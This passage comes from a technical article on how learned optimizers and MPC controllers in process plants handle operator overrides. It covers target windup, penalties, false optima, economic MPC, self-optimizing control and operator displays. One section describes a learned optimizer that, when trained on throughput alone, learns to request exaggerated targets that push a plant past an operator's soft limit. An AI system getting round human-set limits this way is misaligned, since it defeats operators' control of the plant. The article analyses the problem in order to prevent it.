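This evidence applies only partly to process plants. The robot's joint controller does not correct lasting errors, whereas an MPC normally does, so a plant that can hold a target will eventually reach it. An exaggerated target therefore helps only while the plant is still moving or while a limit keeps it from the target.

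Suppose the MPC closes a fifth of the gap between feed and target in each five-minute step, and the feed is 50. A target of 54 raises the feed to 50.8 in the first step. A target of 70 raises it to 54, after which the policy can send 54 to hold it there. This is an efficient way to speed up a slow MPC, but if the connection fails after the first message, the MPC continues towards 70. If engineers retune the MPC to close half of the gap in each step, a target of 70 raises the feed to 60 in the first step.

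Levers also help a policy that cannot observe a limit. Suppose the capacity in the feed-and-heat example is 10 on half of all days and 8 on the others, and the policy must send the same request every day. A request of (6, 2) earns 26.4 on average and (6, 1) earns 26. A request of (7, 3) earns 27 on average, with 28 on normal days and 26 on restricted days, and no request earns more on either kind of day. This target lies so far beyond the limits that it only gives the MPC a direction, as a set of prices would, and the MPC finds the best allowed point itself.

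When an operator's limit is soft, the learned optimizer can push the plant past it by requesting a target far beyond it. In the one-variable example with a soft limit of 8, a target of 28 moves the plant to 10, where the optimizer would have put it without the operator's limit. If the reward rises with throughput and has no penalty for crossing the new limit, continued training pushes the optimizer toward such targets. A target calculation that replaces the 28 with 8 prevents the optimizer from exceeding the limit this way.

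In process plants, the evidence that optimizers use targets as levers is indirect. Bloor and colleagues' reward does not rule out levers, which could explain the hierarchical agent's overly aggressive responses, although the MPC's tuning is at least as plausible an explanation. On Imubit's direct route to the control system, windup protection would block large exaggerations. A plant could check for levers by comparing targets with measurements when no limit is active and the plant has had time to settle.

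### Relabelling and penalties

Unreachable goals are an old problem in hierarchical reinforcement learning, where one learned policy sets goals for another. Wang and colleagues cite 2018 work by Nachum and colleagues, in which the upper policy's actions are desired states and the lower policy is rewarded for reaching them. Early in training, the lower policy misses most of its goals, so the upper policy gets a misleading record of what its goals achieve.

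One remedy is relabelling, in which the training software replaces a missed goal in the record with the state that the lower layer reached. In the feed-and-heat example, it would change a request of (8, 5) to (6, 1). The new record is accurate, because a request of (6, 1) would have put the plant at (6, 1). But it no longer shows what happens after a request of (8, 5), so nothing discourages the policy from sending that request again. After a long override, few recorded requests would exceed the operator's limit, and the policy would have to find the better operating point again by exploring.

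The other remedy is to penalize requests that the lower layer cannot meet. A common penalty subtracts from the reward w times the squared distance between the requested and applied actions. With w = 1 in the feed-and-heat example, a request of (6, 1) still scores 26 during the cut, while (7, 3) scores 21 and (8, 5) scores 6. The three requests produce the same outcome but now receive different rewards.

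Later experiments mostly support the penalty. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reviews several penalties, some constant and others proportional to the correction. It reports that training with a filter makes learning more efficient and sometimes improves the final result. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which proportional penalties often did better than constant penalties or no penalty, and a later experiment on a real quadrotor that confirmed this.

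In their experiments with an algorithm whose policy samples actions from a learned distribution, the penalty clearly improved results on a pendulum and a quadrotor. It helped slightly on an energy-management task that balances indoor temperature against electricity costs, and slightly worsened results on a navigation task where the shortest path runs close to the obstacles. The penalty's weight needs careful tuning because larger values could significantly reduce performance on the pendulum.

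A process unit that earns most at its limits resembles the navigation task more than the pendulum, so a penalty may reduce its profit. In the example where the capacity is 10 on half of the days, a penalty with w = 1 moves the best single request from (7, 3) to about (6.3, 1.7) and lowers average profit from 27 to about 26.7. The penalty makes the request more realistic and keeps it from growing without bound against a soft limit, but the policy still has no information about which days are restricted.

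### False optima in models that fit well

So far, the optimizer's model of the plant has been accurate except for the missing limit. A learned model can also predict measurements well and still identify the wrong operating point as best. Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026), in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, tested this on a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate, a chemical used in paints and adhesives.

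The simulated plant has one best operating point, and searches from many starting points found no other. The researchers generated training data by randomly varying the feeds, recycle streams and reactor temperature around that point, then limited the optimizer's search to the range the data covered. This test is easier than one on most real plants would be, because the training data were richer than engineers can usually collect and the models never had to extrapolate.

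They trained two kinds of model, each from 20 random starting points. The hybrid model kept the known mass balances and used neural networks only for the reaction rates. The black-box model learned the reactor's behaviour entirely from data. On held-out data, the hybrid models' errors were about 2% of the average concentration and the black-box models' about 5%. Models trained from different starting points made almost the same predictions, which engineers would normally take as a good sign.

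Choosing operating points with these models produced many false optima. The worst points chosen with the hybrid models earned just over 30% less than the plant's true optimum, and the worst chosen with the black-box models earned more than 50% less. Dake and colleagues conclude that with losses this large, a plant might do better without real-time optimization. The plant's profit at its optimum is 7.4% of revenue, so a 2% error in predicted revenue would equal 27% of the profit. Many commodity chemicals have similarly thin margins.

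The data contained enough information to find the true optimum. A conventional model whose rate equations had the correct form lost at most 1.3% of the profit, even with noisy measurements. Neural networks trained directly on reaction rates, which plants can rarely measure, also found the optimum. Further training on concentrations then moved those networks away from the correct solution. A lower learning rate reduced this drift, but only because it kept the networks closer to the solution they already had.

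The study covers one simulated process and includes neither an MPC nor an override. It is still relevant to overrides because a new limit restricts the optimizer's search to part of the model's range, where the highest predicted profit may be a false peak that the optimizer would not have chosen before. An override may also take the plant into rarely recorded conditions, and Dake and colleagues expect the models to be more fragile when data from a controlled plant vary too little.

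An MPC does not protect against this kind of error. If the false optimum satisfies every limit and the plant can hold it, the MPC will reach it with no target gap, and the console will show the plant running as requested. Refitting the model later with data from the false optimum should correct the predicted profit there, but the next search may find another false peak. A policy trained inside such a model could learn the same false optimum and, once frozen, would keep sending the plant there.

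Dake and colleagues want vendors to show that their models can find the known optimum of a benchmark plant before anyone uses them on a real one. If a plant's operators override limits, the test should also include tighter limits. Engineers could tighten each important limit in the simulated plant, calculate the new optimum, and check whether the learned model still finds it.

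## Ways to pass an operator's limit back to the optimizer

A learned model that finds the right optimum under tighter limits is useful only if the running optimizer receives those limits. In many designs, the limits an operator enters reach only the MPC. Engineers have five main ways to deal with this. Two send information up to the optimizer, and three change the MPC so that it depends less on up-to-date targets.

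### Solving again with the current limits

The most direct remedy is to copy the MPC's limits into the optimizer's problem whenever a limit changes, then solve it again. The copy must include any MVs the operator has fixed and any CVs that are out of service. In the feed-and-heat example, this recovers the 1.2 of profit lost to the disagreement between the layers. An optimizer with a neural model can do this without retraining, but a fixed policy can do it only if it was trained with that limit as an input.

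*Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (Rebello, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) tested solving the optimization repeatedly with a neural model, on a simulated plant that separates methane from carbon dioxide. In each cycle, a bed of solid material takes up carbon dioxide at high pressure and releases it at low pressure. The plant is at steady state when each cycle looks like the last. The network predicted seven results, including purities, recoveries and energy use, from the feed flow and five operating settings, and a search algorithm used these predictions to look for the best settings.

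The researchers gave the optimizer five problems in a row, each with a different objective or different limits. The minimum methane purity was 90% in the first problem, 95% in the second and 80% in the fourth, which also had a new ceiling on energy per cycle. The network needed no retraining between problems, and each solution took 83 to 98 seconds on a small virtual machine. Once the plant settled, it met every limit, and its purities and recoveries were within 1.7 percentage points of the predictions. The optimizer had kept its predictions 2 percentage points above each lower limit on purity or recovery, which covered the prediction error.

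Rebello and colleagues used no MPC or other dynamic control layer, so that they could observe the optimizer's decisions directly. They applied each solution in a single move, and the process violated its limits during the transitions. After the first move, methane purity fell to 74% and stayed below its 90% limit for three cycles. After the third, carbon dioxide purity stayed below 85% for seven cycles. The researchers say that limiting these excursions would take a gradual transition or a dynamic controller. The results are good evidence that a neural-model optimizer can accept new limits, but they don't show how well it works with an MPC that is enforcing those limits at the same time.

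The optimizer also ran only when the plant was at steady state, which took 18 to 20 cycles, or very roughly two to four hours, to reach after each move. A traditional optimizer waits for steady state because it uses the measurements taken then to update its model. An operator's new limit doesn't require a model update, so the software could solve again immediately with the existing model.

However, operators often tighten a limit because something in the plant has changed, and the new limit carries no information about that change. In another test, Rebello and colleagues raised the carbon dioxide in the feed from 40% to 50%. Methane purity fell from 92.3% to 76.9%, and solving again would have returned the same settings because feed composition was not an input of the network. After the network was trained further on 43 new samples, the optimizer found settings that brought purity back to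 90.3%. The predicted purity was 92.2%, so the error used up nearly all of the 2-point margin.

Those samples would be slow to collect on a real unit because the plant must settle at a new operating point for each one. A cycle lasts about 13 minutes at the settings in use when the feed changed, so at 16 cycles per sample, the 45 samples that the researchers attempted would take more than six days. They report that purity was below its limit in only 4 of the 35 cycles after the final move, but that count excludes the cycles spent sampling.

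#### Limits the optimizer's model doesn't contain

Copying limits works only if the optimizer's model includes the limited variable, and an upper layer often has a coarser model than the MPC. *Bridging the Gap Between Planning and Control* (Lu, 2014) describes a Honeywell design for this case. One upper MPC coordinates a whole refinery, and a separate MPC below it runs each process unit. Lu points out that the lower controllers' limits change over time, so they may become unable to carry out a plan that was once feasible. If the upper controller still sends them that plan, a lower one can violate its CV limits for a long time.

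In this design, the software runs a unit's optimization an extra time with a different objective, to push the variable that both layers share as far as the unit's current limits allow. In Lu's example, a hydrocracker (a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products) is running at a feed of 33. The calculation returns a maximum of 38 and identifies the limits active at that point. The upper controller then treats 38 as a "proxy limit" that stands in for all of the unit's own limits.

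On the distillation column, the same calculation would return a maximum feed of 50 after the operator cut the steam. The optimizer could then plan correctly even if its model had no steam variable.

A proxy limit is calculated on the assumption that the unit may move all its other variables to reach it. In Lu's illustration, raising the feed from 33 to 38 also moves one of the other MVs from 16 to 2.3 and another from 105 to 40. When the layers share several variables, a separate limit on each one is also not enough. With a capacity of 8, the feed-and-heat column can reach a feed of 6 or a heat of 4, but both together would need a capacity of 14. The optimizer would need the combined limit, a + 2b ≤ 8, where a is the feed and b is the heat.

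### Returning the steady state the MPC is aiming for

The MPC can send up a result instead of its limits. After each target calculation it returns the steady state it is aiming for, y_s, and the optimizer adds its next correction to that value:

```
y_r(new) = y_s + a
```

Adding the correction to the MPC's own target also prevents windup, and it slows ordinary moves much less than adding it to the measured value. Suppose the MPC closes a fifth of the gap between the feed and its target at each step, and the optimizer adds 0.5 tonnes an hour each time. If the optimizer adds to the measured feed, the target is always 0.5 ahead, so the feed rises by 0.1 per step. If it adds to the MPC's own target, that target rises by 0.5 per step, and the feed soon rises almost as fast.

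The returned value also helps the optimizer distinguish a slow plant from a restricted one. If the plant is merely slow, the MPC's target still equals the requested value, so a target gap indicates that a limit is holding the plant back. The air separation agent's 17 inputs included neither its last request nor the MPC's target, and adding both would have given it this information.

But an optimizer cannot identify the limit from the steady state alone, or tell which way to move along it. In the feed-and-heat example, the MPC returns (5.6, 1.2) after the cut. An optimizer that still assumes a capacity of 10 will request (6, 2) again and get (5.6, 1.2) again. If a policy instead adds 0.1 to both feed and heat at every step, the MPC raises feed by 0.04 and lowers heat by 0.02 each time, and after ten steps the column reaches the best point, (6, 1). The remedy therefore works much better with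 an optimizer that keeps testing small changes than with one that recalculates the same answer from an outdated model.

### Suspending the targets tied to the override

When an operator enters an override, the software can stop passing on the optimizer's targets for the variables the override affects. The MPC then stops tracking outdated targets and regains the degrees of freedom they used. For example, three targets on the distillation column use all three MVs. If the operator fixes the reflux, suspending one target lets the MPC meet the other two, provided the remaining MVs can control them independently and no other limit prevents it.

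Profit depends heavily on which target the software suspends. In the feed-and-heat example, both targets are tied to the capacity limit. If the software suspends the heat target, the MPC keeps the feed at 6 and can give the remaining capacity to heat, which earns 26, the best possible profit. If it suspends the feed target instead, heat stays at 2, the feed falls to 4, and profit is 20, less than the 24.8 the column would have earned with both outdated targets in place. If it suspends both, the plant's operating point depends on the costs the engineers built into the MPC.

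The earlier price change made heat the more valuable use of capacity. If a rule always suspended the heat target, the column would earn 14, whereas suspending the feed target would let it earn 16. The software therefore needs some economic information to decide which target to suspend.

It also has to determine which variables an override affects. The MPC's model shows this in principle, but in a large controller one limit may affect most of the others. Operators can help with this. *Switching off*, an article in The Chemical Engineer on why operators disable advanced control, recommends that designers ask several shift operators how they run the unit by hand, including which constraints they watch and what they do to relieve each one. If operators relieve a flooding column by cutting feed, then an override on the pressure drop should probably suspend the feed target.

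A suspended target also needs a rule for when to restore it. If the operator has to restore it by hand, it may stay off for days after the limit is gone. If it returns automatically, the software should first get a new value from the optimizer.

*Human-in-the-Loop*, a 2020 conference presentation, describes an MPC designed to control some of a plant's outputs while an operator controls the others. Its simulations were simple, and the main purpose was operator training.

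### One controller for profit and limits

An economic MPC uses the plant's operating cost or profit over the prediction horizon as its cost function and the current limits as its constraints, so it has no targets that can go out of date. When the operator cuts the capacity from 10 to 8, the controller includes the new limit in its next calculation and moves the feed-and-heat column towards (6, 1).

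*Integration of Real Time Optimization with Model Predictive Control* (Shamaki, 2021) compares one-layer and two-layer designs on a simulated oil field. Two wells share a pipe to the surface, and operators inject gas into each well to make the oil lighter and easier to lift. Too little gas leaves oil in the ground, and too much gives diminishing returns. The best injection rates depend on how much gas comes up with the oil, and this ratio changed several times during the simulation.

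In the two-layer designs, an optimizer calculated the best injection rates and an MPC moved the wells towards them while keeping other variables within their ranges. One version of the optimizer waited for steady state before updating its model, and the other updated it continuously. The one-layer design added the gradient of the profit function to the MPC's cost function. This simplified form of economic MPC avoids solving a large nonlinear problem at every step.

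| Design | Total profit (million dollars) | Average computing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, optimizer waits for steady state | 2.449 | 0.304 |
| Two layers, optimizer updates continuously | 2.454 | 0.329 |
| One layer | 2.453 | 0.088 |

The profits are almost identical. The one-layer controller needed about a quarter of the computing time but took longer to settle after each disturbance, and Shamaki warns that it depends heavily on its tuning. One reason for proposing the one-layer design was to avoid conflict between the layers. This comparison doesn't test that advantage under an override, because the disturbances changed the gas ratio, not an operator's limits.

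An economic MPC also can't do everything a learned upper layer does. The agent in the air separation study planned around electricity prices 12 hours ahead. An MPC with a one-hour horizon wouldn't fill the tank for the evening, and a much longer horizon would take more computation.

Soft limits need extra care in this design, because the controller weighs the profit from crossing a limit directly against the penalty. The profit gained by relaxing a limit by one unit is called its shadow price. In the feed-and-heat example after the cut, one more unit of capacity allows half a unit more heat, which earns 1, so the shadow price of capacity is 1. With a soft capacity limit and a penalty T per unit of slack s, the controller solves:

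```
maximize    4a + 2b − T·s
subject to  a + 2b ≤ 8 + s
            0 ≤ a ≤ 6,   b ≥ 0,   s ≥ 0
```

If the penalty T is less than 1, each unit of slack earns more than T, and the controller keeps adding heat until something else stops it. If T is more than 1, the column stays at 8. But the shadow price can change when the limit does. If the operator cuts the capacity to 5, the column can no longer take the maximum feed, and another unit of capacity would allow more feed and earn 4. With T = 2, the controller would respect a limit of 8 but run at 6 when the operator had entered 5. The penalty therefore has to exceed the highest shadow price possible under any allowed limit, and the engineers have to check it again when prices rise.

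### Holding variables that stay near the optimum

A one-layer controller needs an accurate dynamic model of the plant, and many plants do not have one. Graciano, Jäschke and colleagues keep two layers for this reason in *Integrating Self-Optimizing Control and Real-Time Optimization using zone control MPC*. They add that operators may accept two layers more readily because they can still set the familiar setpoints by hand if the optimizer fails.

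Their method changes which variables the MPC holds between optimizer runs. They look for self-optimizing variables, combinations of measurements whose best values barely change when the plant is disturbed. Suppose that when the feed gets heavier by one unit, the best value of a temperature y₁ rises by 2 and the best value of another temperature y₂ rises by 1. The best value of each temperature moves, but the best value of this combination does not:

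```
c = y₁ − 2·y₂
```

If the MPC holds the measurement combination c constant, the plant moves close to its new optimum after a disturbance without a new target. In general, the optimizer calculates how the best value of every measurement responds to each disturbance, and the software chooses combinations of measurements in which those responses cancel. This requires more measurements than disturbances. At each run, the optimizer sends the MPC the combinations, their setpoints and the list of active limits.

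The MPC treats all other limited variables as zones, acting on them only when they reach the edge of their range. If a disturbance pushes one to its limit, the MPC enforces the limit and lets c drift from its setpoint.

In a simulated ammonia plant with varying feed flow and composition, the largest loss of profit was about 10% with ordinary setpoints for pressure, temperature and recycle flow, and about 1% with self-optimizing variables and zones. Self-optimizing variables without zones appeared to give more profit than the true optimum in some conditions, but only because the plant broke a limit on the recycle flow.

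Graciano and colleagues also simulated two distillation columns that separate benzene, toluene and xylene. After a change in the feed, the new controller reached the best profit before the optimizer's next run, while the ordinary MPC stayed at a less profitable point until the optimizer updated its setpoints. Toluene purity, which had to be at least 95%, briefly fell to 92.2% with the new controller and to 86.6% with the ordinary one. Neither controller prevented the violation because the limits were soft.

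Graciano and colleagues tested their method on disturbances rather than operator overrides, but it handles an override in much the same way. A tighter limit acts like a disturbance that makes a new limit active, and the MPC enforces it immediately. When the limit conflicts with several self-optimizing variables, the MPC's weights determine which of them drifts. Graciano and colleagues used simple weights, but they note that engineers could derive them from the optimizer's profit function, so that the compromise reflects profit and not just how far the variables drift.

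The method doesn't handle a limit that stops being active. The MPC keeps the variable at its bound until the next optimizer run. Suppose the most profitable steam flow is 12 tonnes an hour, and the optimizer last ran while an operator's cap of 10 was active. The operator then raises the cap to 14. The steam flow stays at 10 if the software stored the number 10, and rises to 14 if it stored an instruction to stay at the limit. Either way, the flow is 2 tonnes an hour from the best value until the optimizer runs again. Graciano and colleagues consider this less serious than failing to enforce a newly active limit, because the loss grows with the square of the error rather than in direct proportion to it, and so is small for small errors. But lifting a large restriction can produce a large error, so the software should run the optimizer whenever a limit is relaxed.

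Researchers have begun to learn these variables with neural networks. Zhuo, Chen and colleagues trained a policy on a simulated reactor whose feed temperature varied randomly (*Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They defined the variable as c = u − f(y), where u is the valve opening and f is the network, and used a PI controller to hold c at zero. The average reward was −0.84, compared with −0.90 for an earlier method that learns from steady-state data and −3.23 for a fixed temperature setpoint. The fixed setpoint was a weak comparison because they optimized it for a single feed temperature.

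Holding c at zero makes the valve follow the network's output, so this learned variable works much like a policy that moves the valve directly. The study did not use an MPC or change any limits. If an operator capped the valve, c could not stay at zero, and the design does not specify how the rest of the plant should adjust. An MPC with zones could determine this, but the combination would need to be tested.

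### Target gaps, active limits and shadow prices

Even with a good automatic remedy, operators need to know how their limit affects the plant. Three pieces of information are particularly useful, and the software already has most of them.

The simplest way is to use the target gap, the difference between the value the optimizer requests and the steady state the MPC is steering toward. If the console shows both, the operator can see that the optimizer requested a feed of 6 and the MPC is steering toward 5.6. But the gap is a poor measure of lost profit.

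A list of active limits can reveal a problem that isn't apparent from the size of the gap. Before the cut in the feed-and-heat example, the maximum feed and the capacity limit are both active. After the cut, the MPC settles at (5.6, 1.2), where only the capacity limit is active. The feed is now below its maximum even though it is the more valuable use of capacity, and an engineer who knows that the column normally runs at full feed would notice.

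*Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, by Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, presents displays built around this kind of comparison. When engineers commission an MPC, they pair each important CV with the MV that normally controls it. Comparing these pairs with the currently active limits shows what has changed from normal operation. The displays arrange this information in a grid of MVs and CVs that users can filter and reorder.

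Their simplest example shows why an operator may need such a tool. A controller with two MVs is running at its most profitable point when an operator tightens the limit on one more CV. The most profitable point moves to a different corner of the allowed region, and one of the MVs now has to move in the opposite direction from before, which might mean cutting the feed or using more steam. The operator might not realize that the tighter limit caused this change.

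Shadow prices also give the optimizer the amount it would earn by relaxing each limit by one unit. In the feed-and-heat example at a capacity of 8, the shadow price of capacity is 1. The shadow price of the maximum feed is 3, because another unit of feed earns 4 but takes capacity from heat that was earning 1. An operator who can safely relax only one of the two limits by one unit would gain more by raising the maximum feed.

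A shadow price is accurate only near the current operating point. For example, the shadow price is 1 at a capacity of 10, which suggests that cutting capacity to 5 would cause a loss of 5. The actual loss is 8, because the last unit of the cut reduces feed instead of heat.

Many industrial MPCs compute shadow prices for their own linear programs, but these are in money only if the program's costs reflect current economics. If the target calculation minimizes squared distance from the request, the equivalent figure for capacity is 0.8, which measures distance and means nothing to an operator. A neural-model optimizer can produce a proper shadow price once it has the current limits. A fixed policy doesn't calculate one, although engineers could estimate it by simulating the plant with a capacity of 8 and then 9.

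An operator who sees that a temperature limit costs thousands of dollars an hour may feel pressure to relax it, because a price display shows what the limit costs but not what it protects. Engineers could leave safety limits out of the display or show the reason for each limit next to its price.

### Operators, displays and workload

Few researchers have measured how well operators work with an MPC. The best-known work is *The MPC elucidator* (Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues, 2002), which began with an analysis of what operators need to know and decide when they supervise such a controller. Guerlain and colleagues found that the existing displays, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, did not effectively support monitoring, diagnosis or control. They then designed a display that presented the same kind of information visually and organized the operator's workspace. Because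 this is a design case study, it is stronger evidence of the problems with existing displays than of how much a better display improves operators' decisions.

About two decades later, Elnawawi and colleagues wrote that many industrial controllers still had the same problems. They say popular commercial packages often rely on static tables and message logs, which even experienced users find cumbersome. Their example, the MPC on the catalytic cracking unit at the Burnaby Refinery in British Columbia, has 64 CVs and 44 manipulated variables and measured disturbances.

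Newer products offer more visual displays. Imubit describes control-room dashboards with charts and matrix views that show the controller's status, its current and projected adjustments, and its predictions. It does not mention a target gap or shadow prices. Where an MPC sits below the learned controller, the projected adjustments may be only requests, and the plant may not follow them when a limit is active.

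One objection to showing operators more data is that they already have too much to watch. Showing a requested value, an aimed-for value and a shadow price for each of the Burnaby controller's 108 variables would add 324 numbers to the screen. Operators usually tighten a limit because something is going wrong, which is a bad time to read extra numbers. A display that operators ignore could be worse than none, because engineers might assume that someone is watching the gap between the requested and aimed-for values.

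Guerlain and colleagues argue that good design can reduce the complexity of working with an automatic controller. The tables failed because operators had to collect numbers from several pages and work out the connections themselves, and a better display can show those connections. After the steam cut on the distillation column, the console could show a single message next to the limit that the operator changed: "Steam limit 10 holds feed at 50. Optimizer requests 60. Cost: 10 per hour." With the prices used earlier, it could add that another tonne of steam would earn 5. The operator would see the effect of the change without the other variables on the screen.

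A rule for when to send such a message could be adapted from the trigger that Rebello and colleagues used for retraining. That trigger adds up the relative shortfall in methane purity at every cycle and acts when the total reaches 0.20, which takes 20 cycles at a shortfall of 1%, or 40 cycles at 0.5%. If an MPC that runs every minute applied the same sum to the target gap, the feed gap of 10 in 60 would trigger a message at the second cycle, and a brief gap during a small disturbance would not. The sum should ignore gaps below a chosen size, because differences between the models often leave a small permanent gap.

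This reply is convincing for a single override. It is weaker when several operators have restricted several variables over a few shifts, because the software may be unable to attribute a gap to one limit. A short list of the overrides in force, with the date and reason for each, would help.

Operators also need practice, even with better displays. A practitioner quoted in Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* says operators quickly lose their feel for how far to move a variable once an MPC does it for them. He recommends realistic training simulators but says they are too expensive for most users. In a partial override, the operator chooses a value for one variable while the controller moves the others in response, which takes a different skill from running the whole unit by hand. Operators could practise this on a simulator that includes the MPC and the optimizer.
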